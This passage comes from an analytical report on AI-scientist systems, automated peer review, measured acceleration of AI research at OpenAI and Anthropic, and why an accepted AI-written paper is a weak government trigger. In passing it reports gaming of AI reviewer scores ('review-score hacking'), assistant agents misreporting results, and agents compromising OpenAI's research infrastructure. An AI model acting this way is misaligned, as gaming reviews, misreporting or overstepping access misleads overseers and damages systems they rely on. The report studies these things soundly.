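The AI Scientist was also working outside its specialty. Its prompts are written for training neural networks, and most of its first runs trained one instead of solving the engineering problem. Meng and colleagues had to rewrite its stage goals and change its prompts in 14 places. They say the mismatch makes two of their checks unfair to it, including the one that compares the code with the method described. They consider the check on scores valid, and the AI Scientist did badly on it. It did well on references because it takes them from a search engine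 instead of the model's memory.

Its code was better than its papers. Meng and colleagues reran the best of its three programs for each of the five problems, and those programs beat the human experts' solutions on four and came very close on the other. The system made good use of a scoring program that showed whether each change helped, but it often failed to describe its work accurately.

### What is an automated reviewer's score worth?

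Most of these figures depend on language models acting as reviewers, and there is good reason not to trust those reviewers very far. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, compared human and AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. AI reviewers' scores correlated only weakly with human scores (r = 0.15, where 1 would be perfect agreement) and more strongly with each other's (r = 0.49). The AI reviewers were also too generous, with average scores of 6.1 out of 10 from Claude and 7.3 from GPT, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers.

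Human scores also predicted the conference's decisions better than AI scores did. When one accepted paper was compared with one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher human average 82% of the time and the higher AI average 71% of the time. The AI scores are therefore better than chance, but adding AI reviewers doesn't help as much as adding people, because AI reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as one another.

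AI reviewers' scores are also easy to raise. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model a paper's source text and an AI review of it, and asked for a rewrite. This cost about 25 cents per paper. Across 60 papers, four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale without any new experiments. Most of the edits were stylistic, such as adding hedges and words like "robust", and many of the others added interpretations that the results didn't support. A system that revises its drafts in response to AI reviews could raise its scores in the same way.

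We should therefore be careful with the review scores reported for Jr. AI Scientist. DeepReviewer, an automated reviewer, gave its papers an average of 5.75, compared with 3.30 for the template-based AI Scientist and 2.75 for the template-free version. Jr. AI Scientist's developers cite these scores in calling it the most capable autonomous AI scientist. But their own inspection and the reviews from Agents4Science, the conference for AI authors, found important limitations. The risks they list include "review-score hacking", trouble with citing and interpreting results correctly, and fabricated descriptions that are hard to detect. DeepReviewer was also one of the three reviewers that accepted the ten papers in *MLReplicate*, most of which human experts then wanted to reject.

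In that study, the automated and human overall ratings had a correlation of 0.29, which could easily be chance with ten papers. The correlations were much higher for soundness (0.77) and the size of the contribution (0.84). Gaddipati and colleagues conclude that automated review may be good enough for coarse filtering but can't replace expert judgment.

The template-free AI Scientist's score of 0 out of 15 is more believable than a high score would have been, because automated reviewers are usually too lenient. The AI Scientist's own automated reviewer, for example, accepts about half of the papers that humans reject. But ScholarPeer may be stricter than most, and because all 75 papers in the comparison were machine-written, the results don't show how many ordinary human papers it would reject. *MLReplicate* provides some reassurance, since it also found no acceptable papers from this system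 using other reviewers, topics and models. Both results are consistent with a low yield, but neither gives a reliable estimate of it.

### Have stronger models removed the problem?

Most of the models in these tests are old. But *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developments up to June 2026, found that end-to-end systems still didn't consistently reach the standard of major venues. Quantity is no longer an obstacle, since one system, FARS, wrote 100 papers in 228 hours.

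*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by Princeton University researchers, reports the most careful test with recent models. The team took the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. They gave the question to an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and work through a long task by itself. The researchers who wrote the submitted paper then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for the conference. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

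They used two papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and one on how to detect when new data differs too much from the training data of TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the language model, a separate computing budget, and full web access. It could also get reviews of its drafts from a second AI and three outside reviewing tools.

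People stepped in three times but did not help with the research itself. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw (the software that ran the agent), extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable rewrite because the first versions were incomprehensible.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
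| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and typeset the papers. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Before seeing any results, nine of the 11 who answered had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix.

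The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the ones the human authors had tried first, but gave up on them after small, weak tests. The agent on the personas question had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and never tried a fundamentally different one. It then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal signals offered no advantage for detecting unfamiliar data. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

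Both projects failed despite feedback. The agents' AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of self-review, and they raised many of the objections human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They gave too much weight to the most lenient outside review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Both projects stopped with less than half of their language-model budget spent. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

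Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden experiments or misrepresented data to make a result look better. The agents dropped attractive early claims when the evidence went against them. Assistant agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught every case. This is a clear improvement on software that copies the best number from another experiment, though two projects are far too few to show that the older faults have gone. The graders also found some of the minor results interesting. For example, earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the personas agent found that training on only the style of such answers didn't have this effect.

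The graders may not have been neutral. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answer to the question, so they may have disliked a different approach. But the agents' own AI reviewers, which had not written a rival paper, made many of the same criticisms. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway loop. They tried to compensate by surveying colleagues with other views and releasing the reviews and the personas project's detailed logs. They withheld the TabPFN project's detailed logs because the original paper was not yet public.

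To check whether better software could get more out of the model, the researchers repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for running agents. The agent again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. This time it also used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It did find and use a real dataset with a shift, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial shifts.

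The graders also judged the papers by the standard of one of the field's top conferences, and the agents had days for questions that took the human authors months. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report failure, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. Reviewers at ICBINB, the workshop for such results, might well have been kinder.

Other recent results are more favourable to the systems. ScientistOne beat the human experts' solutions on all five of its engineering problems. It also narrowly beat the leading entry in a public contest to train the best small language model, scoring 1.0600 against 1.0611, where lower is better, although it had the earlier leaderboard solutions to build on. An automated reviewer accepted six of its papers and none of the AI Scientist's, though both systems used the same language model, so better software around a model can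 produce more papers that such a reviewer accepts. In all of these engineering tasks, the system could check its progress against a score, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had no such score and had to judge for themselves whether an idea was worth pursuing.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5. The result for Opus 4.8 may not hold for those models. In pilot runs with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote papers so poor that the researchers didn't send them to the graders. In the main runs, with reasoning switched on and revised software around the model, the agents wrote literature reviews that impressed both graders.

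## What does frontier AI research require that these papers did not test?

An AI-scientist system has done its job when it has produced a paper, but at a company that builds leading models, a result only matters if it helps to improve a model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI, lists the steps: designing an improvement, writing tests to measure it, building the infrastructure for trying it at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and adding whatever works to a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest.

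The accepted papers cover only the beginning of that list, so how much we can learn from them depends on which part of the work we are asking about.

### Size of the experiments

The AI Scientist's workshop runs were limited to 57 experiments of an hour each, or 57 chip-hours even if every experiment used a whole H100 chip the entire time. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 31 million chip-hours on the same type of chip, roughly 540,000 times as much. Up to 16,000 chips ran at once.

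A large training run also has problems that a small one doesn't. The model is too big for one chip, so engineers split it across many and keep the parts synchronized. With thousands of chips, failures are frequent. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training, or nearly eight a day.

The accepted papers give no evidence about this kind of work, but they are weak evidence that AI could handle the small preliminary experiments developers run before a big one. Zochi's CS-ReFT paper comes closest to such an experiment because it adjusted a real but small language model.

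### Code

Each of the template-free AI Scientist's experiments was in a single file that nobody else depended on or had to maintain. At a frontier developer, experiments often require changing shared code. The change has to work with the programs that load the data and spread training across machines, without breaking colleagues' runs. Somebody also has to review it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

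This is an example of Amdahl's law. The gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by that part's share of the total time. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. The same work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of the original time, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast, and would be only twice as fast if coding took no time at all.

The accepted papers give no evidence about whether AI can work in a shared codebase, and Autoscience blocked Carl from connecting to cloud computers. By 2026, however, AI was doing a great deal of work in shared codebases. Anthropic's figure that AI wrote over 80% of approved code refers to the company's own codebase. OpenAI employees report that coding agents are very good at fixing problems with the internal research infrastructure. Several teams there used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments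 had broken, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

### Choice of problem

A workshop paper needs a question that a few reviewers find interesting, and ICBINB accepted negative results. But a frontier AI developer has a limited number of chips, so it has to choose the ideas most likely to improve its next model. That choice depends partly on knowing what it has already tried, most of which it never publishes.

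The accepted papers are weak evidence that AI systems can choose useful research questions. The AI Scientist proposed 161 ideas for its three submissions, but people chose which ones to pursue. Intology says Zochi picked its own direction within a general area, and reviewers at a strict conference thought the result worthwhile. This suggests that Zochi can find a publishable question, but a publishable question may be of no use to a company training a model.

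In a newer test, described by the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic examined 129 moments when its researchers had taken a detour. Its model Mythos Preview proposed a better next step in 64% of them. This is impressive, but the researchers had gone wrong in every case, which left plenty of room for improvement. A fairer test would include moments when they had chosen well, to measure how often the model would have suggested a worse step.

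OpenAI reports that high-level planning is still a very small fraction of what its agents write. The amount of text isn't a very good measure of planning, since an important decision can take far fewer words than a routine program. But the company also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

### Standard of success

Reviewers score a paper after reading it, but a developer needs to know whether an improvement will still work in a much larger model, and many don't. For example, a penalty that keeps a small network from memorising its 1,000 training examples may not help a large model that sees most of its training text only once.

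Developers therefore try an idea at several increasing sizes and check whether the gain persists. This still leaves a lot of uncertainty. To plan its largest Llama 3 model, Meta ran small experiments using up to 10²² arithmetic operations each, then extrapolated to a final run of 3.8 × 10²⁵, 3,800 times as large as the largest of those experiments.

The AI Scientist's paper gives no evidence on this point, because it tested one tiny network and found no gain that could carry over. CS-ReFT gives weak evidence, because it reported a gain on a standard benchmark but tested only one small model. An ACL meta-review score of 4 for Zochi's other paper is a better sign of quality than a workshop acceptance, but it's still a judgment about a paper.

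### Cost of an error

An error in a workshop paper mostly wastes its readers' time. If a faulty program runs on 16,000 chips for a day, it wastes 384,000 chip-hours, or $768,000 at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. Other projects also have to wait for the chips. An error that nobody notices can be worse, because the company may build its next model around a method that doesn't work.

Agents can also do damage outside their own experiments. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments on 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. OpenAI did much less reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, while teams adapted their work.

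The accepted papers give only weak evidence about how AI handles serious errors, and that evidence is unfavourable. *Compositional Regularization* had test questions in its training data, and the penalty in its code didn't match the one described in the text. Neither fault made the program crash, and the system didn't detect either of them. But models from early 2025 or before wrote that code, so it is weak evidence of how often today's models make the same mistakes.

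### How much of their own research have developers automated?

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements behind this claim itself. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

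By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. The median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices. These figures measure how much the researchers use agents, not how much they gain from them, because eight hours spent on a hopeless approach still count as a full workday.

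The success figures are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed researchers' tasks, and grouped the tasks by how long a human would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group involved at least one human intervention, which could be a small correction or a complete change of approach. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and these may include some of the most open-ended research.

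In 2025, The AI Scientist could work for 15 hours and write a paper without any help. This doesn't show that it was more independent, because its program would produce a paper whether or not the experiment made sense. A researcher at OpenAI steps in because they need the result to be right.

Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI R&D work Claude "leads." Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports on an index the company published in September, which put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, "leads" still means working under human supervision. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026), none of the measured work reached the fully autonomous level.

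Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made these ratings, so the ratings may reflect Claude's errors in judging its own contribution. That 26% of the work may also account for more or less than 26% of what matters for the next model. The rise since February is harder to dismiss than the exact percentage, provided the company rated both months in the same way.

Anthropic also reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though its *When AI builds itself* cautions that this overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate what the increase implies for research. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all his economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree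 with his assumptions, and the one about code quality is especially hard for outsiders to check.

### Has AI research itself sped up?

None of these measures tells us directly whether the models are improving faster. Anthropic has a threshold for that in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out which safeguards it will adopt as its models become more capable. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions:

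- Overall progress in capabilities is going, or Anthropic expects it to go, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that it hadn't reached this point, and that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*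 (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main evidence is a capability index that combines scores on many benchmarks, including scores for models Anthropic hasn't released. The central result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

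That estimate is higher than Anthropic's own earlier ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, takes those earlier estimates from system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the newer estimate also depends heavily on the method.

| Estimate | Speed relative to Anthropic's earlier pace | Reported by |
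|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 | thezvi |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7 | thezvi |
| METR, main index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) | The Indian Express |
| METR, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | Lorica |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 | Lorica |

METR judges overall that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

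The benchmarks may exaggerate the change, because they consist mostly of well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work could be slower. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that the index may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, compares Anthropic's index with the research institute Epoch AI's. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and long, multi-step computer tasks, while Epoch's gives more weight to advanced mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, because coding matters more to AI research.

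METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, enough on its own to raise the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

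Outsiders can't check that 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations are also unsure how to interpret what METR saw. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speedup would give other developers a roadmap. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up the research, though by how much is hard to quantify.

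Anthropic's August finding of no doubling may already be out of date. The company wrote in the filing for its stock-market debut that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The published figures don't settle whether it has. The confidence interval extends from well below 2 to above it, and the policy requires a comparison with the fastest earlier rate, while METR's comparison period may have been unusually slow.

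The way people do the research has changed less than readers might infer from these numbers. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

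We also can't tell from a doubled pace whether progress will keep accelerating. AI assistance could have given research a single boost that levels off, or each better model could speed up work on the next, and one year of data isn't enough to distinguish the two. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in that conclusion.

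### What can better models fix?

Lu and colleagues argued that the flaws in their system's papers shouldn't reassure anyone for long. They wrote that in machine learning, something that begins to work with obvious flaws often becomes surprisingly capable within a few years, through better models, better techniques and more computing power. They cited an estimate that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete was doubling every seven months, and expected many problems with writing and debugging experiments to disappear soon.

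They were largely right about those problems. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents managed the engineering but failed on research judgment. Lu and colleagues had also warned that some faults might last longer. Models are still easy to fool and prone to confident mistakes, and it's unclear whether they can produce an original idea that changes a field.

Small experiments can lead to important discoveries, so their size alone is not a reason to dismiss the papers. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The standard version took 12 hours to train on eight chips, and the larger version took three and a half days. An AI-scientist system with a similar budget could, in principle, discover something that every frontier developer would want. But other researchers had to run much larger experiments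 to show what the transformer could do at scale, and nothing in the accepted papers has led to anything comparable.

Better models can close the gap in skill by writing sounder code, keeping test questions out of the training data, reading their own graphs correctly and judging more reliably which ideas are promising. Better software around the models also helps with some of this.

Research agents can't supply the chips, a frontier company's private code or its records of failed experiments. A university team with an excellent agent could still only test its ideas on the computers it could afford, and would have to guess how those ideas would work inside a system it had never seen. A more capable agent would help the team get further on the same budget by wasting fewer experiments, but someone would eventually have to do the large run. OpenAI expects computing power may become a more important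 limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

Agents inside a frontier developer can already work with its private code and large clusters, so an improvement in their skill can affect the next model almost immediately. The developer also gets the best models first. When METR measured a speedup at Anthropic, the models responsible included three that the company had trained between July and October and not yet released.

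## Why would an accepted AI-written paper be a poor government trigger?

A government that wants warning of frontier research automation has few sources, because the companies hold most of the evidence. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that current reporting laws either don't properly cover AI that a company uses internally or don't specify which figures it must report. An accepted paper is public evidence that doesn't require the company to reveal anything about its internal operations. Conferences announce their decisions, so a government can watch for one with almost no effort, and the reviewers don't work for the company.

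The criterion also has a clear threshold, since a conference either accepts a paper or doesn't. Developers' measures come as percentages and ratios, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes how hard it is to decide what value would indicate excessive risk. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also note that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as generating ideas and choosing between them. A system that produces an accepted paper has at least gone through every stage of research.

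### Has anyone used it?

No government appears to have adopted an accepted paper as a trigger, and the main policy proposals on automated AI research call for other evidence. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who cite the 2025 workshop paper as a sign of progress, want companies to report standard indicators to governments and auditors. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting on the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process, how companies divide their computing power, and how much of their research spending goes to capital. They think no single measure is enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that companies track the experiments their agents run, the agents' error rates and the kinds of problems that researchers delegate to them. The Institute for Progress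 (IFP), an American think tank, proposes 23 measures, starting with company transparency and more money for the government's AI centre.

Forecasters have used something close to this trigger. The Metaculus question *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published* is about three machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, before 2028. In June 2026, the forecast from 118 people was 63%. Another Metaculus question is when a computer will be an author in *Annals of Mathematics*, one of that field's most prestigious journals, and the estimate is December 2028. On the betting site Kalshi, traders exchanged about $30,000 on whether one of those conferences would publish a paper with an AI author in 2025.

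Nobody has officially proposed using an accepted AI-written paper as a government trigger. The idea is still worth arguing against because forecasters already treat such an acceptance as a milestone, and a legislator looking for a simple public test could easily choose the same one.

### Does it track the hazard?

The workshop version of the trigger would have fired in spring 2025, for experiments that ran for at most an hour on small networks. Officials who responded would have investigated Sakana AI, Autoscience and Intology. None was a leading developer of general-purpose models, and Sakana AI's system prompted models that other companies had trained. Even a full investigation of these firms might not have shown how far OpenAI or Anthropic had automated their research.

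A defender of the criterion could reply that the timing was excellent. METR assesses that Anthropic's progress sped up from October 2025, so an alarm in spring 2025 would have given about six months' notice. The two are also plausibly connected, because the improvements that let a model write a passable paper also make it more useful to the people developing the next model.

This reply is right that the acceptance and the acceleration had a common cause, but the six-month gap between them was luck. The acceptance did not indicate whether the acceleration was six months or six years away, and any other sign of better models, such as a new release, would have carried much the same information. A first acceptance can also happen only once. The share of Anthropic's research work that Claude "leads" rose steeply during 2026, and a trigger that had already fired could not have registered the rise.

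The criterion can also go unmet while the hazard grows, because a company can use its AI systems to build better ones without submitting a paper to a conference. A frontier developer that finds a better training method has good reason to keep it secret and use it in the next model. Chan, Winter and colleagues stress that a company can put an improved system to work on its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

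This has arguably happened already under the stricter wording forecasters use. No paper with a listed AI author appeared at the three conferences in 2025, the year Anthropic's pace began to pick up, so a government watching the main conferences for AI authors would not have been alerted. A government watching for workshop papers would have focused on the wrong companies.

### How often would luck set it off?

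The 2021 NeurIPS experiment, which Lu and colleagues used as the human standard for their automated reviewer, also shows how easily luck could set off a government trigger. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers randomly picked 10% of submissions and gave each to two separate committees, neither of which knew about the other. The analysis covers 882 papers, including 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%.

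The most useful number for judging a trigger is how often a committee accepts a paper that another committee has rejected. One committee accepted 96 of the 558 papers that the other rejected, or 17%. If a company submits ten such papers, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − (1 − 0.172)^10, or about 85%. Beygelzimer and colleagues give a lower rate, 14.9%, because they count withdrawn papers as rejected. At that rate, the chance is 80%.

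At a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions, as ICBINB did, three papers with average odds have a 1 − 0.3³ = 97% chance of at least one acceptance. The same arithmetic gives the following chances for other numbers of submissions:

| Chance for each paper | One submission | Three submissions | Ten submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (average paper at ICBINB) | 70% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 17% (paper that one NeurIPS committee rejected) | 17% | 43% | 85% |
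| 5% (a clearly weak paper, for illustration) | 5% | 14% | 40% |

Three average papers would be expected to get about two acceptances, so Sakana AI did worse than that with one. A trigger that fires on the first acceptance doesn't count the two failures.

One of the two assumptions behind these calculations is that the machine's papers are as good as the human papers in the relevant group. Many of the papers NeurIPS rejected were borderline. The rate of disagreement falls from 23% to 16% if we treat the committees as agreeing whenever a chair had marked a borderline decision as one that could go the other way. A machine-written paper with an obvious fault would do worse than 17%, so the table includes a lower figure.

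The other assumption is that each paper's chances are independent of the rest, although papers from one system tend to share its weaknesses. If half of all systems wrote papers with a 34% chance each, and the other half wrote papers with no chance, the average would still be 17%. But a randomly chosen system that submitted ten papers would have about a 49% chance of at least one acceptance, compared with 85% if every paper had an independent 17% chance. The exact odds are therefore uncertain, but in either case submitting more papers makes an acceptance more likely without making the research any better.

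An acceptance is also much weaker evidence of quality when a company has submitted many papers. A paper accepted by one NeurIPS committee had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, nearly three times the 17% chance for a rejected paper. If a company submits one paper and it is accepted, that is modest evidence that the paper is good. If the company submits ten papers like the accepted ones, at least one will almost certainly get in, but ten like the rejected ones would still have an 85% chance of at least one acceptance. A government would therefore need to know how many papers the company had submitted, but companies don't have to disclose that, and NeurIPS keeps the reviews of rejected papers private by default.

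A government can't remove the noise by requiring an honour beyond acceptance, either. NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers for talks and short "spotlight" presentations. In the 2021 experiment, the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for these and agreed on only three. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. A similar experiment in 2014, when the conference was less than a fifth of the size, found much the same level of disagreement.

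### What counts as "AI-written" and "accepted"?

"AI-written" can refer to the text, the experiments, the ideas, or all three. Conference organisers mostly care about the text. In its 2026 position paper track, NeurIPS (2026) lets authors use AI in their research but requires people to write the final paper, using AI only for copy-editing. As worded, the rule allows a person to write up an argument that AI developed. This makes sense for organisers who want to spare reviewers from checking slick machine prose. But a government worried about automated research needs to know whether AI did the research, because who wrote the text makes little difference to the pace of AI progress.

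The distinction matters because AI often does much more of the writing than of the thinking, as authors' declarations at Agents4Science suggested. Armin Chitizadeh, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Sydney who attended that conference, told Scimex, a science news service, the same thing.

"Accepted" is just as loose, since it covers anything from a two-page paper at a workshop to a main-conference paper. Small changes of wording would have given a government completely different answers about 2025:

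| Wording of the trigger | Would it have fired in 2025? |
|---|---|
| A workshop's reviewers give a fully AI-generated paper acceptable scores | Yes, with The AI Scientist |
| A workshop formally accepts a paper that is mostly AI's work | Yes, with Carl and Zochi |
| A main conference accepts a paper that is mostly AI's work | Yes, with Zochi at ACL, if Intology's account is right |
| A conference accepts a paper with an AI listed as first author | Yes, 48 times at Agents4Science |
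| NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR publishes a paper that lists an AI as an author | No |

The last wording comes from Kalshi's *Will a paper with AI as an author be published in 2025?* (2025), which resolved to No despite that year's announcements of AI-written papers. The rules excluded preprints, which authors post without peer review. Zochi's strongest paper was at a conference that wasn't on the list, and Intology names people as its authors anyway. Sakana AI withdrew its paper before publication.

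Such disputes are tolerable in a betting market, where the operator settles them and people lose small sums. If a trigger obliges a government to act, a company has a reason to argue over its wording. Whoever drafts the trigger has to base it either on the text, which is easier to inspect, or on the research, which is what matters.

### Can anyone check who did the work?

Reviewers see only the finished paper, not how many versions the company discarded, what people typed during the run, or who corrected the draft. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* contains this kind of information only because its researchers chose to publish it.

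Main conferences that allow AI assistance require authors to declare it, Yanan Sui told Scientific American, but they usually have no reliable way to check. The organisers of the NeurIPS position-paper track had some success with a detection tool in 2026, but their experience also showed the limits of detection.

The organisers used Pangram, a commercial program that splits a paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words and estimates whether each contains machine-written text. It flagged every passage in 28.2% of the 969 submissions, compared with 8.2% of papers the year before. Pangram can flag a long passage even if AI wrote only part of it, so the organisers ran it again on passages of about 100 words. They then rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review and asked for evidence that another 123 had followed the rules. For 22 of the rejected submissions, the authors had denied using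 AI or declared nothing, and Pangram flagged at least half of the paper.

Pangram appears to rarely mistake human writing for AI writing. Audits put that error rate below 0.1%, and it flagged none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT existed. But in the organisers' tests, which used only ten text samples, it never flagged a passage if AI had completed 20% of it or less. More importantly for a government, Pangram assesses only the writing. It would probably pass a paper that a researcher wrote alone about experiments done entirely by a machine, and it would flag one where the researcher did everything except the writing.

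The NeurIPS organisers asked the 123 authors for an online version history with a draft from before they used AI, a draft from just after the AI's largest edits, and an analysis showing that those edits added no new substance. The organisers expect such records to become standard. This is better evidence than a declaration, but it only covers the document, so it wouldn't reveal whether the ideas in the first draft had come from a chatbot the day before.

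Reviewers also miss problems they could check without access to the author's computer. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL and two related conferences, NAACL and EMNLP, for references to works that don't exist. A program extracted about 740,000 references and looked them up in databases of published work. The researchers then checked by hand the 2,950 papers with unmatched references.

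They found at least one invented reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. EMNLP 2025 had 154 of these papers, including 105 in its main conference or Findings, where the standard is highest. At ACL 2025, which accepted Zochi's paper, 14 of the 1,699 main-conference papers had at least one. The true numbers are probably higher, because they closely checked only certain kinds of reference and gave the papers the benefit of the doubt.

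Sakai and colleagues warn against concluding that AI wrote these papers. An author can copy a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a language model. Even when a model did invent the reference, it may have done nothing else. A clean reference list doesn't show that people did the work either, since The AI Scientist takes its references from a search engine and Google's audit found no invented ones. The study does show how much reviewers miss. Most of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious references among dozens of good ones, and a reviewer with several papers to read in unfamiliar fields is unlikely to look them all up. We can't expect reviewers to certify who did the research if they can't reliably catch false references.

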